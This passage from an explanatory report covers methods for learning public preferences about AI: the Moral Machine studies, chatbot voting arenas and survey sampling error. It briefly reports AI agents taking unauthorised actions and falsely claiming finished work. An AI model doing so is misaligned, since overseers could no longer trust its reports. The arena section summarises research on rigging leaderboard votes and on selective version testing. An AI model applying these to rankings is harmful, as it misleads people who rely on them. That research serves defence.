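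The reweighting changed little. Every effect kept its direction and its place in the order except the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was the second smallest. This is reassuring about those four traits in one country, but reweighting assumes that the players in each cell resemble the people in that cell who never visited the site, and it cannot test that assumption. A 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about car crashes may not think like other women her age. The published error for the age effect, 0.0008, does not account for this risk because it measures only random variation among players.

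Another problem is that worldwide averages depend on how many visitors came from each country. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much weight as India, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues say each option is justifiable and open to criticism, and they keep each country's actual share of visitors.

They also warn that their sample is self-selected and that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". They still think the players resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt self-driving cars first. Carmakers may reasonably study that group, but a car can also hit people who would never buy one. Older people were under-represented among the American players, and they would lose most if cars followed the players' preference for sparing the young.

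### What happens when people can choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, questioned whether the game measures what people want, because a player who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot say so. This is an objection to the game's validity, so a more representative sample would not answer it.

They recruited quasi-representative samples, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, in the United States and the United Kingdom. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of a survey about how to program self-driving cars. In the first, people had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The second added the option of treating the lives of men and women equally.

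In the forced version, 87.7% chose to save women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it, and about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save many people or few. Each participant was randomly assigned to one version, so the extra option almost certainly caused the change. The forced version closely reproduced the Moral Machine's worldwide results, which suggests that the difference between versions does not come from the new sample or the simpler questions.

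Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the game had made people choose between Black and white victims. The pooled answers might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argue that the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), agree that how researchers ask a question can affect the answer, and make three points in defence of the game. The first is that players could treat people equally by ignoring an attribute and choosing on other grounds, so the age effect would have vanished if millions had ignored age. This argument has some force. If 80% of players had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else had always saved the young. It was 0.49, so many players must have taken age into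 account.

Second, they object to the wording. The first two options mention killing, but "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" does not. One could also describe that option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study of 843 Americans. Its third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality in that study was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

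The wording probably explains part of this drop, but the second study also surveyed only Americans and used a different online panel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The third point rests on previously unpublished data from the game. After their 13 decisions, players who agreed to answer more questions saw a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players could put it in the middle to value both equally. Awad and colleagues analysed the sliders of 585,531 players who had moved at least one. The strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained.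 For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common position was the middle. The sliders clearly conflicted with the game only on status, where players had tended to save high-status characters but now mostly chose to value both equally.

However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made in the game. People often stay close to a suggested starting point, and some may want to appear consistent. A player who had saved the young in both age dilemmas might have found the slider well towards the baby and moved it only a little. The final slider settings were therefore likely to match players' choices in the game to some extent, whatever players thought about equality.

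Awad and colleagues partly address this by looking separately at the sliders that people moved, where they found the same pattern. But someone who moves a slider can still be influenced by where it started. A better test would have started the sliders in the middle for a random half of the players. The result for status is more convincing, because players moved that slider away from the suggested position.

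| Attribute | Forced choices in the game | Surveys with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Weak preference for women | 97.9% equal (92.6% with the second wording) | Mostly equal |
| Status | Preference for high status | 84.7% equal (second wording) | Mostly equal |
| Lawfulness | Moderate preference for the lawful | 53.1% spare the lawful (second wording) | Favour the lawful |
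| Age | Strong preference for the young (0.49) | About 80% equal (first wording) | Favour the young |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared. The results of all three methods are compatible with little or no public demand for cars that consider gender, and both alternatives to the game contradict its result for status. The main conflict is over age, possibly because Bigman and Gray asked about a rule, while players of the game judge particular crashes. A rule of equal treatment doesn't determine which way a car with failed brakes should go, so someone could sincerely want cars to ignore age and still save the child when nothing else separates the two outcomes. Awad and colleagues also suggest that people may not yet have settled preferences on these questions, in which case each method would bring out a different part of what they think.

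### From answers to a decision rule

The game's data could in principle be used to program a car. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-step method for doing this and applies it to 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 players.

1. Collect each player's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use them to estimate how much weight each player gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls, the number of dogs and whether the group is crossing legally.
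3. Average the weights of all players.
4. In an emergency, score each available outcome with the average weights and pick the highest.

In the second step, an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by the player's weights. The model then assumes that the probability of choosing outcome a over outcome b is

P(a over b) = Φ(score of a − score of b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a slightly different curve. Suppose one player gives 1 point for every person saved and an extra 0.5 if the person is a child. Saving two adults scores 2 and saving one child scores 1.5, so this player chooses the adults with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%. A second player gives 1 point per person and an extra 2 for a child, so the child wins by 3 to 2. The average weights are 1 and 1.25, and with these the child wins by 2.25 to 2.

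The two players disagree, and the one with the stronger estimated preference prevails. The model estimates strength from how consistently people choose, so a player who follows a simple rule without much feeling can get larger weights than one who cares deeply and hesitates. The result may therefore still not reflect how much people care, which was the earlier problem with votes.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once the average model is in place, it hardly matters which voting rule the car applies, because the Borda count and most other common rules would all accept the outcome with the highest score. Voting rules disagreed in earlier examples, but here the third step has already replaced the players' varied opinions with a single bell-shaped pattern, so the decision to average matters more than the choice of rule.

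To test that step, the researchers compared the average model's decisions with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information from the individual models, but those models may not be accurate, since each player had made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 10 features, models based on 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models based on 100 did so 92.4% of the time. The researchers expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many players, but averaging would not remove a bias that most players share, such as the one against low-status victims.

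*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects minorities. It models a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally, and calculates how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. The minority wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population, and it does worse as the groups disagree about more dilemmas. By the paper's formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, but only about 12% if they disagree about five in six.

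A separate majority vote on every dilemma would be even harsher, because the 30% would never win. But averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, and Feffer and colleagues show that whenever both groups settle on a fixed strategy that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Players of the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since the researchers built the site to study human judgement, not to program cars. People might answer differently if they knew that real cars would follow the result. One alternative is to follow the preferences of a randomly chosen person for each decision, which would give the minority its proportional share and remove the reason to lie. However, few people would accept a car whose behaviour in a crash was chosen at random in this way.

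### Can a poll about crashes tell a car what to do?

Many people object that popularity does not justify a choice. If most players would sacrifice a homeless person to save an executive, that does not make it right to build a car that would do the same. Noothigattu and colleagues answer that ethicists have not agreed on the correct principles, so the best available option is an approximation that society accepts. They would also use their system only where every technical way to avoid the crash has failed and the law does not decide the matter. But disagreement among ethicists does not by itself give authority to the people who chose to visit a website.

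Awad and colleagues say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, but that people will not buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the road if they find the rules unacceptable. A government that refuses to favour children should therefore expect a backlash when a car kills a child, and prepare an explanation. For this purpose, the data only have to predict how people will react. The stronger claim that cars should follow the results would need something like the procedural argument from the previous section, but a self-selected sample does not give everyone affected an equal say.

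Another criticism is that the dilemmas misrepresent driving. They are variants of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. The problem isolates a moral principle by making the outcome of each choice certain. In the game, it is always certain who will die and whether the victim is a doctor or a criminal. A real car has uncertain information about what is ahead, cannot detect anyone's profession, and would usually brake.

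Awad and colleagues accept that the certainty is unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They argue that such crashes deserve attention even though they are rare, because people have to agree on the rules before one happens. They also point out that cars distribute risk even when no one has to die. For example, a car that moves away from a cyclist may come closer to oncoming traffic.

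This last reply is the strongest, but the game's data do not fit the problem it describes. Deciding how far a car should move over requires knowing how much extra risk to its passengers is acceptable for a given reduction in the cyclist's risk. An AMCE does not provide that ratio. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about another project: if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, they do not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. The preference could be slight but widely shared. The game can therefore help to rank considerations, but to set the trade-offs of ordinary driving, a carmaker would need to ask questions that include probabilities.

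### The game as a yardstick for language models

Researchers also give the dilemmas to language models and compare their answers with those of the human players. Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology first tested four models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto then tested 52 in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). They described thousands of crashes in words, told each model to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and calculated its nine AMCEs. To measure each model's distance from the human average, they squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root.

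The model closest to human preferences was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, at a distance of 0.6. Models' preferences were often in the same direction as people's, but stronger. GPT-4's effects for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Newer versions were not reliably closer. For example, the distance for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

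Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations and found that larger models' judgments tend to be closer to people's. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer. Size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

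A short distance shows that a model's choices resemble those of the average player, not that its moral judgement is good. Suppose a model matched the human averages exactly on five attributes but gave no weight to age, gender, fitness or status, as the German commission recommended. Using the rounded human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give, its distance would be √(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.62. It would score about the same as the best GPT-4 and slightly worse than a model that copied the players' bias towards high-status people. Claude 3 Opus, which tended to protect less fit and lower-status characters, had a distance of 1.2, but many people would not consider that tendency a moral failing. Takemoto notes that the measure refers only to the preferences of the game's mainly Western participants and not to any universal moral standard.

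The comparison also confuses disagreement between people with uncertainty within one model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic, where human responses are more graded. But the human figures are graded partly because millions of people gave different answers. To reproduce the age effect, a single model would have to sacrifice the young in about a quarter of age dilemmas, and it is unclear why anyone would want a car to do that. The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the players' choices always picks the outcome with the higher score, so it would probably look exaggerated by this measure too.

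A worldwide average may also be the wrong target for a model that people use in many countries. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) adapts the dilemmas to compare models with people across countries and languages. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' preferences sometimes differ strongly from human ones, and that the same model's preferences can vary with the language used. A developer who wanted a model to match human answers would therefore have to choose whose answers to use, and check the result in every language.

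The models also face the same forced choice as the players. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer the dilemmas in initial tests. An AMCE excludes refusals, so a model's score covers only the dilemmas it answered. When *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models pass the decision to a human, they did so in 68% to 100% of the dilemmas. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which asked people and models to choose between transplant patients, found that models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, and did so much less often than people. A model's apparent preferences, like a human player's, therefore depend partly on which alternatives to choosing the researchers allow.

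## Public sites where volunteers compare or rate AI answers

Visitors to a chatbot comparison site can type any request, whereas players of the Moral Machine chose between accidents that researchers had designed. Two unnamed AI models answer the request side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for the better one, and learns which models they were only after voting. The site's operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes and publish the resulting scores as a ranking.

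The duel, the leaderboard and the hidden identities are all game elements, but the models compete rather than the voters. Voters usually get no pay or score of their own, but they get free use of many models, the small surprise of learning which models wrote the answers, and a chance to influence the industry. LMArena, the company behind the largest site, tells visitors that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

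Bradley-Terry scores show only how the models compare with one another. Some sites let visitors vote that both answers are bad, but the ranking cannot show this, so the best model comes first even if all the models are poor.

### compar:IA, the French government's site

France's Ministry of Culture and its digital affairs directorate run a free comparison site called compar:IA. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), the site is meant to collect French-language data for training and testing models, because existing training data contains little French. For example, French made up only 0.16% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2. The site is also meant to teach the public that models differ and that using them consumes energy. After each vote, it shows the models' names and an estimate of the environmental impact of their answers.

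The site opened in October 2024. By 7 February 2026 it had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and it offered 104 models. About 89% of the prompts were in French and 9% in English, and no other language reached 1%.

Little is known about the voters. The site requires no account and does not collect users' age, education or occupation, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population, as Awad and colleagues did for American players of the Moral Machine. Termignon and colleagues believe the users are disproportionately people already interested in AI. Schools and universities use the site widely, and about 32% of prompts concern science or education. This share may grow, because a national digital-skills platform has added compar:IA to its AI course and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. Prompts about work or confidential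 matters are probably under-represented, since users know the government may publish what they type.

The team publishes the conversations, the votes and users' reactions to individual messages under an open licence. It first uses a language model to screen the conversations for personal data, and withholds the roughly 5% that the model flags. People who reuse the data may not train models on answers from proprietary models. By February 2026, 778 people had requested access to the data on the hosting site Hugging Face. The team surveyed people who had requested access, and of the 25 who replied, mostly academics, about eight had used the data to train models. This is thin evidence that the site's French users have influenced any widely used chatbot, although companies don't have to report how they use the data.

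### The commercial arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders formed a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. By June, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, but the site also offers chats with a single model, which involve no comparison.

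Since September 2025 the company has used the votes as the basis of a business, selling AI developers detailed analyses of how its users judge their models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that these sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the customers that use its evaluations to improve their models.

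In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models' answers, and in May it started counting those votes, so some votes now come from people who did not set out to judge answers. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in these votes: users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

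Outsiders cannot tell how many people voted on Arena, because the votes it has released do not identify the voter (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). One person may have cast many of them. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the users of a rival site run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It found that 88.6% had a college degree and that the median age was 31. Around 60% had judged three or fewer pairs of answers, and people who had judged fewer than 20 supplied 95% of the judgements. No small group dominated the results, but the users were far more educated than the general public.

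### OpenAssistant: volunteers who played for points

OpenAssistant, an earlier open-source project from 2023, also gave its volunteers scores. It aimed to build a public alternative to the feedback data that companies kept private. Volunteers wrote prompts, wrote replies as if they were the assistant, labelled messages for spam and quality, and ranked one another's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The published dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Training on the data improved models' performance on standard benchmarks.

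Volunteers earned points for each task, rose through levels and appeared on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing a reply earned more than writing a prompt because it took more work. Many of the points depended on how other volunteers later judged the work. A reply gained points if they ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints and negative labels. This design rewarded careful work, but also writing whatever other volunteers liked.

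The organisers surveyed those other volunteers through the project's chat server. Most of the 270 people who answered were men, although their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and people who follow a project's chat server are probably among its keenest members, so the true mix is uncertain. A small number of heavy users also produced a significant share of the dataset, which Kilcher and colleagues warn could bias it. Spanish became the second main language, after English, because well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community had promoted the project.

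### Longer and warmer answers win

Voters respond to presentation as well as content. On Scale AI's site, the answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was that much shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may see a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought.

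Long answers could simply be better answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two in 2024 by adding length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that A beats B becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + c × d))

where s is the gap between the two models' scores, d is the difference in style between their answers, and c is how strongly voters reward that style. For length, d is the difference divided by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a very short answer than in a long one. The calculation estimates c from all the duels at once. If models tend to win more often when their answers happen to be longer, it gives the credit to length.

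Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and A usually writes much longer answers. If the extra length accounts for 0.30 of that gap, the remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

This correction noticeably changed the ranking. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Length had by far the biggest effect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis and measured an effect of 0.24 for length, compared with less than 0.05 for any other feature. Very positive answers still beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the number of emojis had almost no effect of its own.

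Both analyses are observational, and the correction can go too far. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate, so the correction would remove credit the model deserved. Randomly showing voters long and short versions of the same content would be a better test, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials.

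### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Companies can also improve their ranking by choosing which version of a model to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million duels and found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

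Picking the highest of several scores tends to give an inflated result, because every score is partly luck. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning a comparison, and a new model's score might have a margin of error of ±20 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies of such a model, the highest-scoring copy would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

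LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is noise. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as people keep voting after the release. It also says that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle.

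The overlap does not refute the criticism, because a company that keeps only the luckier copy benefits from that noise. Fresh votes remove the luck, and since September 2025 the site has marked a pre-tested model's score as "preliminary" until it has enough of them. But a company still gains a real and lasting advantage by picking the version that best suits voters' tastes. LMArena considers this selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that letting companies test dozens of versions and hide the lower scores encourages them to game the ranking.

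Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rose to second place in April 2025, but 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users did not find it better than some models ranked below it. One likely reason is that the version Meta entered was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one it gave the public. The entered version also did less well when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone.

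The critics also argue that large companies get more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of it and open models 38.6%. LMArena objected to how the researchers had counted open models, but its own figure, 40.9%, is close to theirs. The more important dispute is whether the data help a company climb the ranking. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that the test has only 500 questions and is scored by an AI judge. The experiment suggests that developers can train a model to suit the site's voters, but it did not measure any human votes.

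### Could someone rig the votes?

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a program can identify models very accurately from the words in their answers, even when a site hides their names to stop voters from favouring a brand. An attacker could use such a program to vote for one model whenever it appears.

On a site that pairs 100 models at random, each model appears in only 2% of duels. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that an attacker does better by voting in every duel than by voting only in those that include the favourite model. The Bradley-Terry model calculates all the scores together, so a vote against a rival lowers the rival's score even when the favourite is not in the duel, and the favourite may then overtake it. According to a review of this research in *Text-to-Image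 Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), a few hundred well-chosen votes can raise a model's rank substantially.

Rankings can depend on very few votes, even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first. This happens when the top scores are very close, so a narrow lead is weak evidence that a model is better than the runner-up.

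The researchers who identified the hidden models told Chatbot Arena's team about their findings in August 2024, and the two groups then studied possible attacks together. The operators now discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. They also limit how often a repeated prompt can count and remove conversations in which someone asks a model who made it. The attacks in these studies were simulated, so they show that rigging is feasible but not how often it happens.

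### Liking an answer and endorsing a rule

A vote on a comparison site records which of two answers a person preferred for one request, just after reading them. It does not show whether that person would want AI systems to follow the same pattern in general. A developer could win votes by making every answer longer and more cheerful, but few voters would probably propose this as a rule.

The evidence on this gap is mostly indirect. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Presumably few of them would say an assistant should value good grammar more than truth. In the same study, collecting separate ratings for accuracy and other qualities made AI judges considerably better but did not significantly improve the ratings from crowd workers. One possible explanation is that people care about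 accuracy but often miss errors, in which case asking them to reflect on their values would not help much.

Surge AI rechecked 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had named a winner, random votes would have disagreed with Surge about half the time. But Surge sells human evaluations of AI and competes with Arena for customers, so this is weak evidence about the votes as a whole.

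Votes also depend heavily on the request. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. They think this is because some users ask to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast me". A developer would be wrong to read those votes as a general preference for hostility. The requests may also be unusual. Termignon and colleagues suspect that many visitors have no real task in mind and type short questions to test the models.

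Votes can still capture preferences that stated rules miss, because people do not always know what they will find useful. Someone who says an assistant should be brief may learn more from a long explanation and vote for it every time. When a vote conflicts with a stated rule, the vote may be the one to keep.

Other kinds of behaviour do not show up in votes because voters cannot see them. For example, someone who reads an AI agent's report that it has finished a task may not know that the agent skipped half of it. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses records of real sessions to measure how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished. Most people would probably endorse rules against all three, but the public supplies only the sessions, and Arena decides what counts as a failure.

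## Surveys and mass interviews: who is heard and who is missing

Game sites, chatbot arenas, and surveys or interviews with open invitations have self-selected samples because they take anyone who chooses to join. Quota samples match the population on chosen traits, but researchers usually fill each quota with volunteers, often members of an online panel who are paid to answer surveys. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, such as a register of addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection.

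Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares a probability sample to a spoonful of soup. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however large the pot. Random selection serves the same purpose as stirring, but researchers cannot make the people they select reply. Statisticians warn in Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* that even random samples can be heavily biased because of who is willing or able to respond.

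### Why 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

Meng derives an exact formula for the gap between a survey's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answers the survey. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's opinions differ, and is 0.5 when a yes-or-no question splits the population evenly. ρ is the correlation between holding the opinion and answering the survey, and is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer. The formula follows from algebra and assumes only that people report their opinions truthfully.

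Suppose 1% of a population of 230 million answers a survey, half the population holds an opinion, and the correlation between holding it and answering (ρ) is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025, so the survey finds 52.5% support instead of 50%. The 2.3 million answers are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, which typically has the same error (0.5 / √400 = 0.025).

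A tiny difference in behaviour is enough to cause this error. A correlation of 0.005 arises here if 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of everyone else answer the survey. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't help much. If the correlation were 0.05, answers from half the population, or 115 million people, would be only as informative as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

A large sample also makes the error harder to notice. For 2.3 million answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 percentage points, so the survey looks precise even when it is 2.5 points off.

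Meng took the figure of 0.005 from a real case. In a large survey before the 2016 US election, people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it, with a correlation ρ of about −0.005. Meng could calculate this only because the election result showed Trump's actual share of the vote. Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered. Those who survey people's values about how chatbots should behave rarely have anything like an election result to check their findings against.

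Vaccination records made another check possible in 2021. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that in April the survey was less accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been. A poll of 1,000 people by Axios and Ipsos came close to the official figures. Its organisers accounted for education, race and political party, and gave tablets with internet access to people who were offline.

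### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Post-stratification, the reweighting that Awad and colleagues applied to the Moral Machine's American players, can correct only for traits the organisers recorded. In a hypothetical online survey of 1,000 volunteers on whether an assistant should give medical advice, the organisers could reweight the answers by age only if they had recorded the volunteers' ages.

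| Group | Share of population | Would say yes | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, uses chatbots | 25% | 80% | 720 |
| Younger, does not | 25% | 40% | 80 |
| Older, uses chatbots | 25% | 60% | 180 |
| Older, does not | 25% | 20% | 20 |

In the population, 50% would say yes, but 72% of the volunteers do. Younger people make up half the population but 800 of the volunteers, so the organisers give the two age groups equal weight. The result falls to 66%, the average of 76% among younger volunteers and 56% among older ones. This is still 16 points too high, because weighting by age corrects the surplus of younger people but not the surplus of chatbot users, who make up 90% of the volunteers in each age group.

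If the organisers had also asked about chatbot use, and knew how common it was in each age group, they could weight all four groups and get 50%. But 20 older non-users would then represent a quarter of the population, so each of their answers would count 12.5 times. A few unusual people among them could noticeably shift the total. As with the Moral Machine, weighting also cannot correct for any difference between the non-users who answered and those who did not.

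### Three ways to ask the public about AI

Three recent projects asked large numbers of people about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that Claude conducted in one week of December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports a survey of Americans carried out at about the same time but published later. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises a series of online discussions called Global Dialogues.

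| | Claude interviews | Survey of Americans | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80,508, in 159 countries and 70 languages | 51,993, aged 16 and over | More than 6,000, in 70 countries, over seven rounds |
| Recruitment | Open invitation to everyone with a Claude.ai account | YouGov's online panel, with quotas in each state | With Prolific, which supplies paid research participants |
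| Can speak for | Claude users who chose to take part | Americans online, if panel members resemble others of the same background | Online research participants in many countries |

According to Anthropic, its researchers set the goals of an interview study, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers revise them. Claude interviews each person in their own language and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. It then sorts the transcripts into themes, and researchers check the findings.

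The follow-up questions brought out answers that a fixed questionnaire would probably have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families.

The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common each view is. About 23,000 of the interviewees lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together almost half the total. Only about 5,000 lived in South Asia, which has roughly a quarter of the world's people. Anthropic rated 67% of the interviewees as positive about AI overall. It first described this as a share of "people", then corrected the word to "interviewees" the next day. It warns that these were active users who had found AI worth using, and that Claude asked about hopes before concerns. Some interviewees may have been more polite about AI because an AI was interviewing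 them.

The survey of Americans also reached people who do not use AI. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states, with quotas for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Anthropic then weighted the answers by those traits and by state to match the US population. Anthropic reports a national margin of error of ±0.6 points, about what a simple random sample of 27,000 people would give. A simple random sample as large as the survey would have a margin of ±0.43. The survey's margin is probably wider because of the weighting, since people in small states were over-represented and each had to count for less.

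That margin does not cover the kind of error that Meng's formula describes. People who join a survey panel may differ from others of the same age, gender, education, race and state, and the survey left out Americans who are not online.

The survey also suggests how misleading a sample of AI users would be. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. But 74% of the heaviest users, who use AI daily both at work and at home, wanted the government to be involved in AI, close to the 71% among all respondents. A survey of frequent users would therefore have understated the fear of job losses but been about right on government involvement, which illustrates Meng's point that the same data can be good for one purpose and useless for another.

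Jobs were counted as a concern for 22% of interviewees and 64% of survey respondents, but the interviews and the survey differed in their questions as well as their samples. Claude waited for interviewees to raise concerns themselves, while the survey listed 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried. We therefore can't tell from these two figures how much of the gap is due to who took part.

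Global Dialogues is the most ambitious of these projects but has the smallest sample. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, run with Prolific and with Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on one another's. The project calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe". Its seven rounds had just over 6,000 participants in total, an average of about 860 per round. If they were spread evenly across all 70 countries, each round would have about a dozen people per country, which is too few to describe any one country.

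The project also reports that 67% of people worldwide use AI for emotional support at least monthly. The true figure is probably far lower, because many people have never used a chatbot. The finding that 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives is likewise safer to read as describing only the participants. The project repeats some questions in every round. If it keeps recruiting in the same way, changes between rounds should be more reliable than the percentages themselves, because much of the bias will stay the same.

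### What OpenAI's grant teams found in 2023

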